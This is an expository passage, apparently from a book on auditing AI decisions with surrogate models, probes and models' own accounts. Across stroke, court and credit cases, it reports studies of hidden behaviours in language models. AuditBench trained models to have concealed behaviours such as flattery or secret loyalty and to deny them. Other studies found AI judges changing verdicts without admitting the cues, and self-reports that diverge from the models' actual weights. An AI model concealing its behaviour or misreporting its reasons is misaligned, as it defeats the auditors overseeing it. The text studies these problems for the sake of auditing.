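In practice the drop would be smaller, because the auditor fits her surrogate to the flawed model, and the surrogate's weights absorb some of the flaw. If 30 percent of patients meet one condition, 20 percent meet the other, and the two are unrelated, 6 percent meet both. A weighted sum absorbs 40 percent of the variance of a shift in that group. This leaves an unexplained variance of about 0.034 and an R² of 0.98, which few auditors would investigate. The drop is smaller than the ordinary differences between kinds of model, since the analyst's surrogates had an average R² of 0.988 for the logistic regressions and 0.925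 for the neural networks.

The flaw that reversed the effect of unconsciousness changed only 1 percent of predictions, but it has the largest variance in the table. The formula squares the shift, so one patient moved by 3.85 counts as much as 15 patients moved by 1.0. For an unconscious patient with a 95 percent risk of death or dependency, a shift of 3.85 would lower the prediction to 29 percent. A milder error that affects far more people could produce the same variance of 0.15, so an auditor should report the number of people affected and the size of the shift separately. This flaw could also leave little residual if the surrogate has a weight for unconsciousness, because that weight can take the wrong sign too.

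Calculating fidelity for each group helps when the auditor knows which groups to check. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this by sex or race for models of income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21 percent lower than the average. But no auditor would routinely check fidelity for women with hemianopia. The 21 yes-or-no inputs in the stroke data make 210 possible pairs, so the auditor has to search for such groups, as in the loan audit.

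### False alarms

GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. The 96 runs produced 1,132 reports, and the program could check 1,089 of them. A reported subgroup or step passed if the model showed a shift of at least 0.25 in the stated direction, and a reported reversal passed if the factor's average effect was reversed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10 percent of the reports to fail, but 60 percent did.

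Most of the failed reports described real behavior of the model. In 412 of the 655 failures, the model did what the report described, but by less than 0.25. In another 79, it did so only for some patients. Liu and Yang could not find in the model what the remaining 164 described, which were 15 percent of all checkable reports. They devised these categories after seeing the results, and different cut-offs would change the shares. Runs on boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions do move in small steps, produced about 20 reports each, while runs on logistic regressions produced fewer than two.

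In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem listed. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and runs on clean models listed 17 problems on average, compared with 10 for flawed ones. The first problem listed for a clean model passed the check in six runs and was absent from the model in eleven. A reader therefore can't tell whether a model is flawed from the first problem listed without checking that problem, which requires only more queries and no patient outcomes. The six problems that passed may be real faults, since "clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw.

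Auditors may find it harder to clear a healthy system than to find a fault. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the internal weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. The model identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five healthy ones without being forced to answer. Because the networks were supposed to follow a written protocol, Nusrat and Nusrat could also compare their decisions with it directly, which separated every flawed network from every healthy one in under a second. A bank could do the same for any lending rule it can write down exactly.

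### A pattern in the model may not be true of patients

The stroke models have no noise, so any residual from a surrogate is systematic. It can be mistaken for knowledge, especially when the model predicts well. Liu and Yang tested whether such patterns are knowledge, using the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra read from the eight clean models. These relationships went beyond the established risk factors, so a short surrogate would often leave patterns like them in its residual.

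Each relationship was tested on patients who entered the trial after March 1995, whose data had not been used to train the models. The test added the relationship to a regression of the outcome on all 25 inputs. The relationship counted as holding if its effect had the predicted sign and a 95 percent interval that excluded zero.

| Source of the relationships | Number tested | Held in later patients |
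|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's reading of the clean models | 601 | 11% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% |
| Regression scan of the training data | 101 | 28% |
| Established risk factors | 17 | 100% |

The relationships from the models did better than random pairs, but most of them did not hold. Some of those that failed may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. The regression scan, which skipped the models and searched the patient records directly, had a higher success rate partly because it proposed only its strongest candidates. After Liu and Yang removed every relationship that failed the same test on the training patients, the success rates were similar, at 33 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 30 percent for the scan. Nearly all the GPT-6 Astra relationships that passed both tests were also on the scan's list.

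A flexible model picks up chance patterns from its training data and applies them consistently to every new patient, and retraining it may not expose them. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients, for whom they knew every true relationship. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients all had a negative interaction between two laboratory values (−0.55, −0.57 and −0.85) that was not in the simulation. So if the loan auditor finds a repeatable residual, even one that several versions of the system share, the bank still needs repayment records from later borrowers before it treats the residual as a discovery about lending.

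### Smaller and unannounced flaws

Liu and Yang acknowledge that their stroke result comes from one language model, GPT-6 Astra, and one dataset. The dataset is public and much analysed, so the model may have been trained on some of its results. The patients also differ from those in many hospitals today. Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska (2011), in *The International Stroke Trial database*, note that none of them received drugs to dissolve their clots. This difference matters more for the relationships than for the planted flaws, which an auditor can find without knowing anything about current treatment.

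The planted flaws were also large. None in the stroke models was nearly as small as the 0.20 error the loan auditor found in one group's scores. Each flaw was also an exact rule added to the model's output, whereas real faults usually come from training data and may be less sharply defined. The earlier simulations did include a fault that came from training data. Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds of death for women farmers over 65 by 3.0 in the training labels, as might happen when families take dying patients home and nobody records the deaths. The network's predicted log-odds for this group fell by only 1.60. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs with a calculator, whether it could see the network's weights or only its predictions. It also raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network.

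The same test compared two scripted searches of the residuals. One checked every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions, with an optional age limit, and found the women farmers, though it put the age limit at 70. The other fitted a small decision tree to the residuals and missed them because it picked out patients with unusual lab test values instead. An auditor who uses only one search method could easily conclude that there is no flaw.

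The most serious limit is that the stroke prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. Other planted-flaw studies suggest that this helps a great deal. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) gave a language model code for 48 flawed simulations of trading strategies and 48 matching clean ones. Without a list of possible flaws, the model caught 35 of the flawed versions and wrongly flagged 45 of the clean ones. With the list, it caught all 48 and wrongly flagged 10 clean ones. When the prompt also mentioned that clean versions were common, it flagged no clean ones. A weaker model given this last prompt still wrongly flagged 38.

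People also benefit from knowing what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment with 200 participants, some of whom were warned about misleading signals that an image classifier might be using. None of the three explanation methods led the unwarned participants to clearly reject a flawed model, and only one worked even for those who were warned.

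Audits of language models face the same difficulty. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) reports that such audits were effective only with hints about the planted behaviour. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An auditing agent that could only chat with these models, and had ten guesses about each, identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better.

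In the stroke audit, GPT-6 Astra had a complete list of the 25 inputs, and every planted flaw depended only on them. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would discover a cue missing from her list, like the guarantor or the postcode in the loan example. The loan auditor's colleague could test this by making his planted penalty depend on something in the free-text box, such as a mention of divorce. He could repeat the test with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 so that she can report the size below which she usually misses the flaw.

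## Surrogates of language-model judgments, and what the models say of themselves

The stroke models turned 25 listed inputs into a number. A language model can read a whole document, and an auditor can ask it what it relied on. Researchers have fitted surrogates to language models that judge court cases, borrowers, job candidates and other models' answers, and some have compared the fitted weights with the models' own accounts of their decisions.

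### Ten models and a court

Weller and Barkett tested whether language models weigh the facts of a case as an organisation does. They started with 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights under Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. The language model GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles.

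Weller and Barkett fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and another to each model's, using the same cues on a common scale. They compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity. If a and b are the weights of the court and the model, it is

cos = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Suppose a bank gives income a weight of 0.8 and debts a weight of −0.6. A system with weights of 0.4 and −0.3 has a similarity of 1 to the bank, because only the proportions matter. A system with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which counts debts in the applicant's favour, has a similarity of 0. A system that reverses the signs of both of the bank's weights has a similarity of −1.

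Cosine similarity equals G, the match between two sets of predictions in the lens model equation, if the cues are uncorrelated, but the two measures can differ widely if the cues are correlated. For example, a judge who uses only income has a cosine similarity of 0 to one who uses only savings, even if income and savings are so closely correlated that G is 0.9. Two judges with a low cosine similarity may therefore rarely disagree about real cases.

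Similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84:

| Model | Similarity to the court |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.71 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 |

Neither a model's price nor its results on general benchmarks predicted its rank in this list. The top three may be closer to the court than they look, because the court's weights are estimates. If chance accounted for a third of the variation in those estimates, a model with exactly the court's policy would score only about 0.82.

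Models with more similar weights also agreed with the court's decisions more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across the ten models and three versions of the prompt. We would expect this from the lens model equation, in which accuracy rises with G when the other terms stay about the same.

One of the other two prompts described the court's policy by labelling each cue a strong, moderate or weak indicator according to its fitted weight. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the gain was statistically significant for three that had started lower. GPT-5.4-nano went from −0.21 to 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to 0.63. These two could evidently apply the court's priorities when the prompt stated them.

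The last prompt described how each model's weights differed from the court's and included an instruction to correct itself. This prompt was less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved about as much as before, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had nearly matched the best model, fell from 0.84 to 0.50.

### A bank's old credit decisions

The second organisation was a German bank. Its records describe 1,000 borrowers by 20 cues and label each a good or bad risk. Five of the ten models judged the same borrowers, and Weller and Barkett compared them on 600 cases, half good risks and half bad.

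| Model | Similarity to the bank | Accuracy | AUC for predicting the model's decisions | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 0.93 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 48.3% | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 48.8% | 0.94 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 44.2% | 0.94 | 50.5% |

Accuracy, measured as agreement with the bank's labels, was close to 50 percent for every model, but their policies clearly differed. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated almost nobody a good risk, while GPT-5.4-mini approved two thirds.

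The fourth column shows how well a regression on the cues predicted each model's decisions on cases not used to fit it. The same kind of regression predicted the bank's labels with an AUC of only 0.78. So the models followed policies that were easy to recover but had almost nothing to do with the bank's, and a high-fidelity surrogate of any of them would accurately describe poor judgment. In the lens model equation, Rs was high and G was near zero, as it was for the experts who predicted violence.

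The models were unsurprisingly more predictable than the bank, since they saw only the 20 cues, whereas a loan officer also meets the applicant. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the officers' decisions, but other researchers often use them as a record of who repaid. If they are, the "bank's policy" is a model of who repaid, and the low similarity means that the language models misjudged risk, not that they departed from the bank's way of judging it.

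Telling the models the policy helped less with the bank than it had with the court. All five moved towards the bank's weights, but none got above 0.21. When Grok 4.1 Fast learned that it was approving too few applicants, it approved 99.5 percent of applicants.

Discrimination law today protects three of the cues in the bank's records, so matching the bank closely on those would be undesirable. Weller and Barkett measured what share of each set of weights fell on two of them. For personal status and sex, the share was 0.16 for the bank and averaged 0.08 for the models. For being a foreign worker, it was 0.13 for the bank and averaged 0.11 for the models. The bank's shares for these two cues were about the same as for housing or length of employment.

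After the models learned the bank's policy, their weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and their weight on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. But the weight on foreign-worker status fell for four models and stayed the same for the fifth, and the average weight on personal status and sex barely changed. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models resisted the discriminatory part of the policy, but add that they may be bad at adopting an arbitrary policy and that the task may be too hard for them. The weights are also relative, so when the weight on the checking account grows, the others tend to shrink even if the model treats foreign workers exactly as before. An auditor could settle whether it does by changing only the applicant's foreign-worker status on the form.

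### How readable are language models' policies?

Other studies have found language models just as easy to model. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used a randomised factorial design to make candidate profiles, and a weighted sum of their attributes explained 90 percent of the variance in Gemini 2.0's scores. The corresponding figure for human judges is 64 percent, based on the average correlation of 0.80 in Karelaia and Hogarth's review. Some of the difference comes from noise in human judgments, and some from the use of profiles that contain only the listed attributes.

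*JudgeProfile* (2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers. It predicted each model's overall choice from that model's verdicts on separate attributes of the answers, and was right about 82 percent of the time. The researchers also fitted each model's attribute weights separately on two halves of the data. After correction for the smaller samples, the two sets correlated at 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different models correlated at only 0.61 on average. This is good evidence that the models have different priorities, because if estimation error alone explained the differences between models, the two halves would have disagreed as well.

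### Rules for an AI that grades text

Models that grade or screen text are harder to describe with a table of cues, because nobody has decided what the cues are. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* addresses this with CLoVE, an algorithm that explains single verdicts, and GloVE, an algorithm that merges those explanations into a set of rules for the whole policy.

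Suppose a safety filter labels the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE prompts a second language model for concepts that support each possible verdict. It then uses LIME, the local surrogate method, to find the words that most affected the filter's verdict. A further model call discards any concept those words don't support. The result has the form "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context".

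GloVE collects thousands of such concepts in a graph, linking those that appeared in the same explanation. It repeatedly groups similar concepts and has a language model suggest a common label for each group. A fact-checking program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each label. GloVE keeps the label that covers the most concepts and merges them under it. The final rules have the form "harmful if X, despite Y or Z".

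The researchers applied GloVE to two safety filters on seven datasets. Its rules agreed with Granite Guardian on between 71 and 98 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, and with Llama Guard on between 57 and 97 percent. The highest figures are the least informative, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a surrogate that labeled everything harmful would do almost as well there. On XSTest, which includes innocent requests that sound dangerous, agreement was 74 percent with Granite Guardian and 60 percent with Llama Guard.

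An older method that builds a decision tree from individual words agreed with Llama Guard slightly more often than GloVE did on five of the seven datasets. But on XSTest its F1 score was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE. F1 is high only when a surrogate flags most of the texts that the filter calls harmful and few others. The word-based tree therefore missed nearly all of the harmful texts, and it matched the filter mainly by calling texts harmless.

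The researchers also altered the texts and counted it as a strength of GloVE that its rules held up better than the filters. In one test, they pasted unrelated material around each text. On one dataset, this lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points and raised the rules' accuracy by 4. That robustness would be an advantage in a replacement filter, but in an audit it is a failure of fidelity, because the surrogate doesn't show the filter's weakness.

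In a small user study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues read either GloVE's rules or the word-based explanation and then predicted the filter's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60 percent of the time and the others 58 percent, no real difference, though the colleagues found GloVE's rules more useful. The low score is partly due to the rules themselves, since someone who applied them perfectly would have matched the filter on only 60 to 74 percent of such prompts.

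### Where AI graders and people differ

Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge, their regression model of the gap between AI and human ratings, to six AI judges on two datasets. One contains 2,780 answers that people rated on a five-level scale, and the other contains 5,000 questions for which people chose between two chatbots' answers.

Maia Polo and colleagues began with 47 features of the answers, from word count to creativity, and combined those that were strongly correlated. Three differences between the models and people stood out in the chatbot data: all six models gave less weight than people to length and to creative or engaging writing, and more weight to bold text. All six also gave less weight to length in the other dataset. This contradicts the common view that AI judges favor long answers too much. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to method, because they compared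 individual answers whereas the earlier work compared whole systems.

There is another possible explanation, which is the same problem as the loan auditor's inaccurate income column. Bridge assumes that once the features are accounted for, nothing else separates the model's score from the human one. Suppose people score an answer as length + content, and a model gives length exactly the same weight but adds an error of its own:

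human score = length + content
model's score = length + content + error

If content, length and error are unrelated, and content and error vary equally, the best prediction of the human score is 0.5 × the model's score + 0.5 × length. Length helps because it is part of what people value and, unlike the model's score, contains no error. Bridge would give length a weight γ of −1, wrongly implying that the model undervalues length.

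The same thing would happen with creativity or any other quality people like, and it would be worse for weaker judges. As expected, GPT-4.1-nano had the largest gaps for length in both datasets, and the much stronger GPT-4.1 had the smallest. This doesn't prove that the preference for brevity is an artefact, but an auditor should test it by lengthening some answers without improving them before reporting it. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates are associations, not causal effects, and that leaving out relevant features can distort them.

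Bridge can also use 20 to 320 human ratings to adjust an AI judge's probabilities to match people's more closely, even without any features. This use depends less on interpreting the weights correctly.

### What people know about their own weights

An auditor could ask a judge what weights it uses instead of inferring them from thousands of decisions. Psychologists tried this early on. Hoffman, for example, had his judges divide 100 points among the cues. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the first decade of such work in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and concluded that people tend to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. A few years later, Nisbett and Wilson went further and argued that people often make up plausible reasons for what they do.

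Later experiments found more evidence that people know their own judgment policies. A person might know her policy without being able to express it as numerical weights, which is an unusual task. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, therefore tested whether people could recognize their policies instead. They showed each person a set of policies recovered by regression, including the person's own, and many could pick theirs out.

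*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test with 32 British family doctors. The doctors were no better at identifying their own stated policies than the policies that regression had recovered from their prescribing. Their descriptions apparently captured nothing familiar to them that the regression had missed.

When studies ask for numerical weights, the stated and recovered weights typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. The highest figure in the literature is about 0.80, from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, in which people made choices such as which home to rent.

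### Asking a model for its weights

Researchers can install chosen decision weights in a language model, which they can't do with a doctor. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights for each character and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without showing the models the weights.

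The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and recovered the weights by logistic regression. The recovered weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, using separate sessions so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. The models' reports correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

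Common sense can't explain this, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions, before this training. The models' answers correlated with the recovered weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

Next they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also asked the models to make their own choices for 100 new characters, to test preferences that nobody had instilled.

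| Model | Preferences | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Instilled | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instilled | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | The model's own | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The model's own | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The lower two rows matter most to an auditor, who wants to know about policies that nobody installed on purpose. But they are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the new characters' preferences weren't random and a model could score well by guessing what most people want in a breakfast cereal. The researchers estimated each character's five weights from only 50 choices, or 100 for the new characters, so none of the correlations could be expected to reach 1.

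Researchers disagree about whether such reports show introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats related findings as evidence that models' awareness of their tendencies is at least partly introspective. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out guessing from the prompt. But they point out, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that training may have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model could then produce its reports from that description without introspecting.

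An auditor can use an accurate report wherever it comes from, but a stored description could be wrong or out of date while the choices look fine. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found this problem when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. All the models learned to choose by the instilled weights, but only the largest came to report those weights with any accuracy. The reports of two mid-sized models correlated negatively with the weights they used.

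In a closer study of the largest model, its choices also came to match the intended weights earlier in training than its reports became accurate. Partway through training, the weights recovered from its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the recovered weights at only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report its weights. A bank that updates its system therefore can't assume that the new version's reports will be as accurate as the old one's. Atkinson and colleagues also found differences inside the network between accurate and inaccurate reporters, so there may be ways to check a report other than comparing it with behaviour.

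### Stated reasons for single decisions

Most explanations people get from an AI system concern one decision rather than a policy. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether such explanations match a surrogate. They gave language models pairs of drugs, public policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A drug, for example, was rated on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients stick to it. Neither option was better on all four attributes, and the model had to choose one option and name the most important attribute.

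The researchers tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning. For each, they fitted a logistic regression to its choices on 400 problems, using the difference between the two options' ratings on each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times that difference, so the regression can also be used to identify a decisive attribute, the one that contributes most to the predicted option.

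On 100 new problems, the surrogates predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices. The attribute a model named matched the one its surrogate identified in 61.0 percent of cases. This agreement ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini on public policy with extended reasoning. Reasoning raised agreement for three of the four models and lowered it for Ministral.

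In many of these problems, the chosen option is better on only one or two of the four attributes. By a rough calculation from the design, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would agree with the surrogate about half the time. That is a fairer baseline for the observed 61 percent than the 25 percent expected from guessing among all four attributes. Perfect agreement is also unrealistic, because when the surrogate predicts the wrong option, its decisive attribute favours that option, and a sensible explanation of the actual choice will name a different one. The realistic range is therefore about 50 to 80 percent, and the models were about a third of the way up.

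### Which account is wrong?

A judge's stated policy can differ from the one recovered from its judgments even when the judge knows its own policy. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the comparison involves two attempts to recover a policy, one by statistical modelling and one by asking the judge, and either can go wrong.

The surrogate's weights may be unidentifiable when cues are correlated, and its form may not match how the judge decides. Correlation was less of a concern for Freedman and Toni because they made up the options themselves. To check the form, they replaced the weighted sum with a table that could hold a separate estimate for every combination of differences. The table predicted 80.6 percent of choices, hardly more than the weighted sum, and picked out the same decisive attribute in 93 percent of cases. This is only moderately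 reassuring, because 400 problems are too few to fill a table with hundreds of combinations, and the table fell back on an additive formula where it had little data.

Noise affects both the surrogate's account of a model's choices and the model's own. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem with the attributes and options in a different order, two of a model's choices agreed 73 percent of the time. At that rate, no formula based on the two options alone could predict more than about 84 percent of choices, so the surrogates were near the limit. The attributes that a model named in its explanations of the same problem agreed only 62 percent of the time, hardly more often than they matched the surrogate.

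Some of the disagreement is also about close calls. If safety contributes 0.9 to a choice and efficacy 0.8, naming efficacy is hardly a mistake. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest together, models named a different attribute from the surrogate 42 percent of the time. Where the gap was widest, they did so 11 percent of the time. (These figures use the option that the model actually chose.)

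"Most important" can also mean several things. A cue can be the most important in the overall policy without being the most important in a particular case, so two different answers can both be right. In the loan surrogate, a single missed payment counts heavily against an applicant, so a loan officer might reasonably call payment history the most important cue. But an applicant with no missed payments may be approved mainly because of her income.

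Interventions provide the best evidence on which account to believe. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model's own account and the surrogate identified different attributes, and removed each attribute separately. Removing the surrogate's attribute changed the choice in 59 percent of cases, and removing the model's changed it in 36 percent. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 60 and 31 percent. So the surrogate was more often right about what mattered, though the attribute from the model's account also affected many choices.

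The surrogate also can't have been the main problem when the weights were instilled, because the largest Qwen3 model's recovered weights matched the intended ones at 0.82 but its reports matched the recovered ones at 0.25. Weller and Barkett found a similar conflict between reports and fitted weights in the credit data, although nobody knows the true weights there. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8 percent of cases. But after it learned the bank's policy, that cue's share of its fitted weights fell from 0.15, which was close to the bank's 0.13, to 0.03.

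All these experiments favour the surrogate in one respect, because the models received only a short list of attributes that the researchers already knew. A bank's language model receives whole files. If the auditor asks it about Applicant C and its answer mentions the relative who will guarantee the loan, a regression on the auditor's four columns could not have found that cue. She can then delete the sentence about the relative from the form and see whether the score falls.

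If it doesn't mention Applicant E's postcode, however, she has learned very little. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues about an answer's source, its date or the people involved, and found that AI judges often changed their verdicts without acknowledging the cues.

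## Probes and replacement models inside the network

If the bank lets the auditor look inside its language model, she doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation of Applicant E's score. While the model processes a form, each layer produces a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The auditor can record these numbers and check whether they encode the postcode. She can also try to rewrite them as a sum of readable parts, which leaves a residual, as a surrogate does.

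### Searching for one property

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no property z, such as whether the applicant lives in a penalised postcode, it is usually a logistic regression:

log-odds(z = 1) = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network, w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The auditor records h for a few thousand forms, labels each form, fits w and b, and measures the probe's accuracy on forms she held back.

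The loan surrogate is also a regression, but it predicts the judge's score from readable cues. The table compares both regressions with a third kind, the encoding probe.

| | Surrogate | Probe | Encoding probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | The judge's output | A readable property | The activations |
| From | Readable cues | The activations | Readable properties |
| Needs | Cases, cues and outputs | Cases, labels and access to the network | Cases, labels and access to the network |
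| What a good fit shows | The cues are enough to reproduce the output | The activations carry information about the property | The properties account for much of the activity |
| What the residual contains | Noise, missing cues, curves and interactions | Labelling errors, and information that is absent or in a form the probe can't read | Activity unrelated to the listed properties |

A probe doesn't involve the judge's score, so even if it identifies the postcode perfectly and has no residual, the auditor doesn't know whether the postcode affects the score.

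*Beyond Decodability* (Chrupała, 2026) proposes the encoding probe to address two weaknesses of ordinary probes: they don't let analysts directly compare how much different properties contribute to the activations, and correlations between properties can distort their results. For example, a probe for postcodes may partly be detecting income. An encoding probe uses both properties in one regression to predict the activations, so the auditor can see how much each improves the prediction when the other is already included. In Chrupała's tests on models of text and speech, grammatical features and features of individual words contributed independently.

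### When a network doesn't use what a probe finds

The postcode is printed on the form, so a probe will probably find it in the activations whether or not it affects the score. A probe can also succeed by memorising, because one that reads 3,000 activations has 3,000 weights, enough to learn many arbitrary patterns.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for memorising in 2019, which they called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A network has no reason to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang compared this with the probe's accuracy on the real property:

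selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

The loan auditor could test her probe by labelling each postcode with a coin toss and training the same kind of probe to predict those random labels. If accuracy is 96 percent for the penalised postcodes and 93 percent for the random labels, the probe is mostly memorising each postcode's label. Scores of 94 and 60 percent would be better evidence that the network itself groups the penalised postcodes together. Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks, a popular kind of probe, predicted random labels nearly as well as parts of speech. Linear probes were about as accurate on parts of speech but much less accurate on random labels.

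Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for use in 2021 by removing the property and checking whether the network's behaviour changed. To remove what a linear probe detects, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along its weights:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) × w

w · h′ is now zero for every form, so the probe gives the same answer for every applicant. A new probe may still be able to predict the postcode using another direction, so the researchers repeat the subtraction until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then they run the rest of the network from h′ and compare its output with the original output. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions, because any removal does some damage.

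Elazar and colleagues tried this on the language model BERT. They found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not indicate how much BERT's word predictions depended on that property.

Removing a property can also remove correlated properties. If postcodes and incomes share a direction in the activations, the subtraction will disturb both, and the auditor may attribute an effect of income to the postcode. When the property is a field on the form, editing the form is a cleaner test. Removal is more useful for something she can't edit, such as whether the model treats an applicant as dishonest.

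### Reading an AI grader's preference

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) used probes and interventions to study language models that grade other models' answers. One of its benchmarks, LLMBar, contains pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better, often because it is longer. Fifty open models compared each pair in both orders, and their verdicts, averaged over the two orders, agreed with human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same models' activations agreed with the labels 84.6 percent of the time.

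The probes could have learned only that the shorter answer usually wins, a rule that is right about 80 percent of the time on LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed everything in the activations that nine surface features, including length and position, could predict. The refitted probes scored 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels. About half of the probes' advantage over guessing remained. Some of that remaining advantage could come from surface features the researchers didn't measure.

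The table shows six of the eight benchmarks on which they compared pairs of answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdicts, both orders | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes helped most where length alone predicted the human labels well, and hardly at all elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, length alone did better than the probes. On two other tasks, where the models scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probes gave no advantage. The LLMBar result therefore doesn't show that activations are generally a better guide to quality than verdicts.

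Mukherjee and Sitaram establish that a probe can decode a preference from the activations and that changing the activations changes the verdict. Whether the model used the decoded preference to reach its verdict is a separate question, which they leave open.

Their evidence for the second claim comes from 41 of the models. When they copied activations from a run on an altered prompt into the original run, verdicts began to flip at a median of 58 percent of the way through the network, but they could not read the final verdict from the activations until about 91 percent. They also found a direction in the activations that corresponded to answer length. Removing it changed the bias towards longer answers from 0.41 to −0.11, but the models agreed with people no more often than before. This suggests that length bias was not the only thing keeping the models from using the information that the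 probes found.

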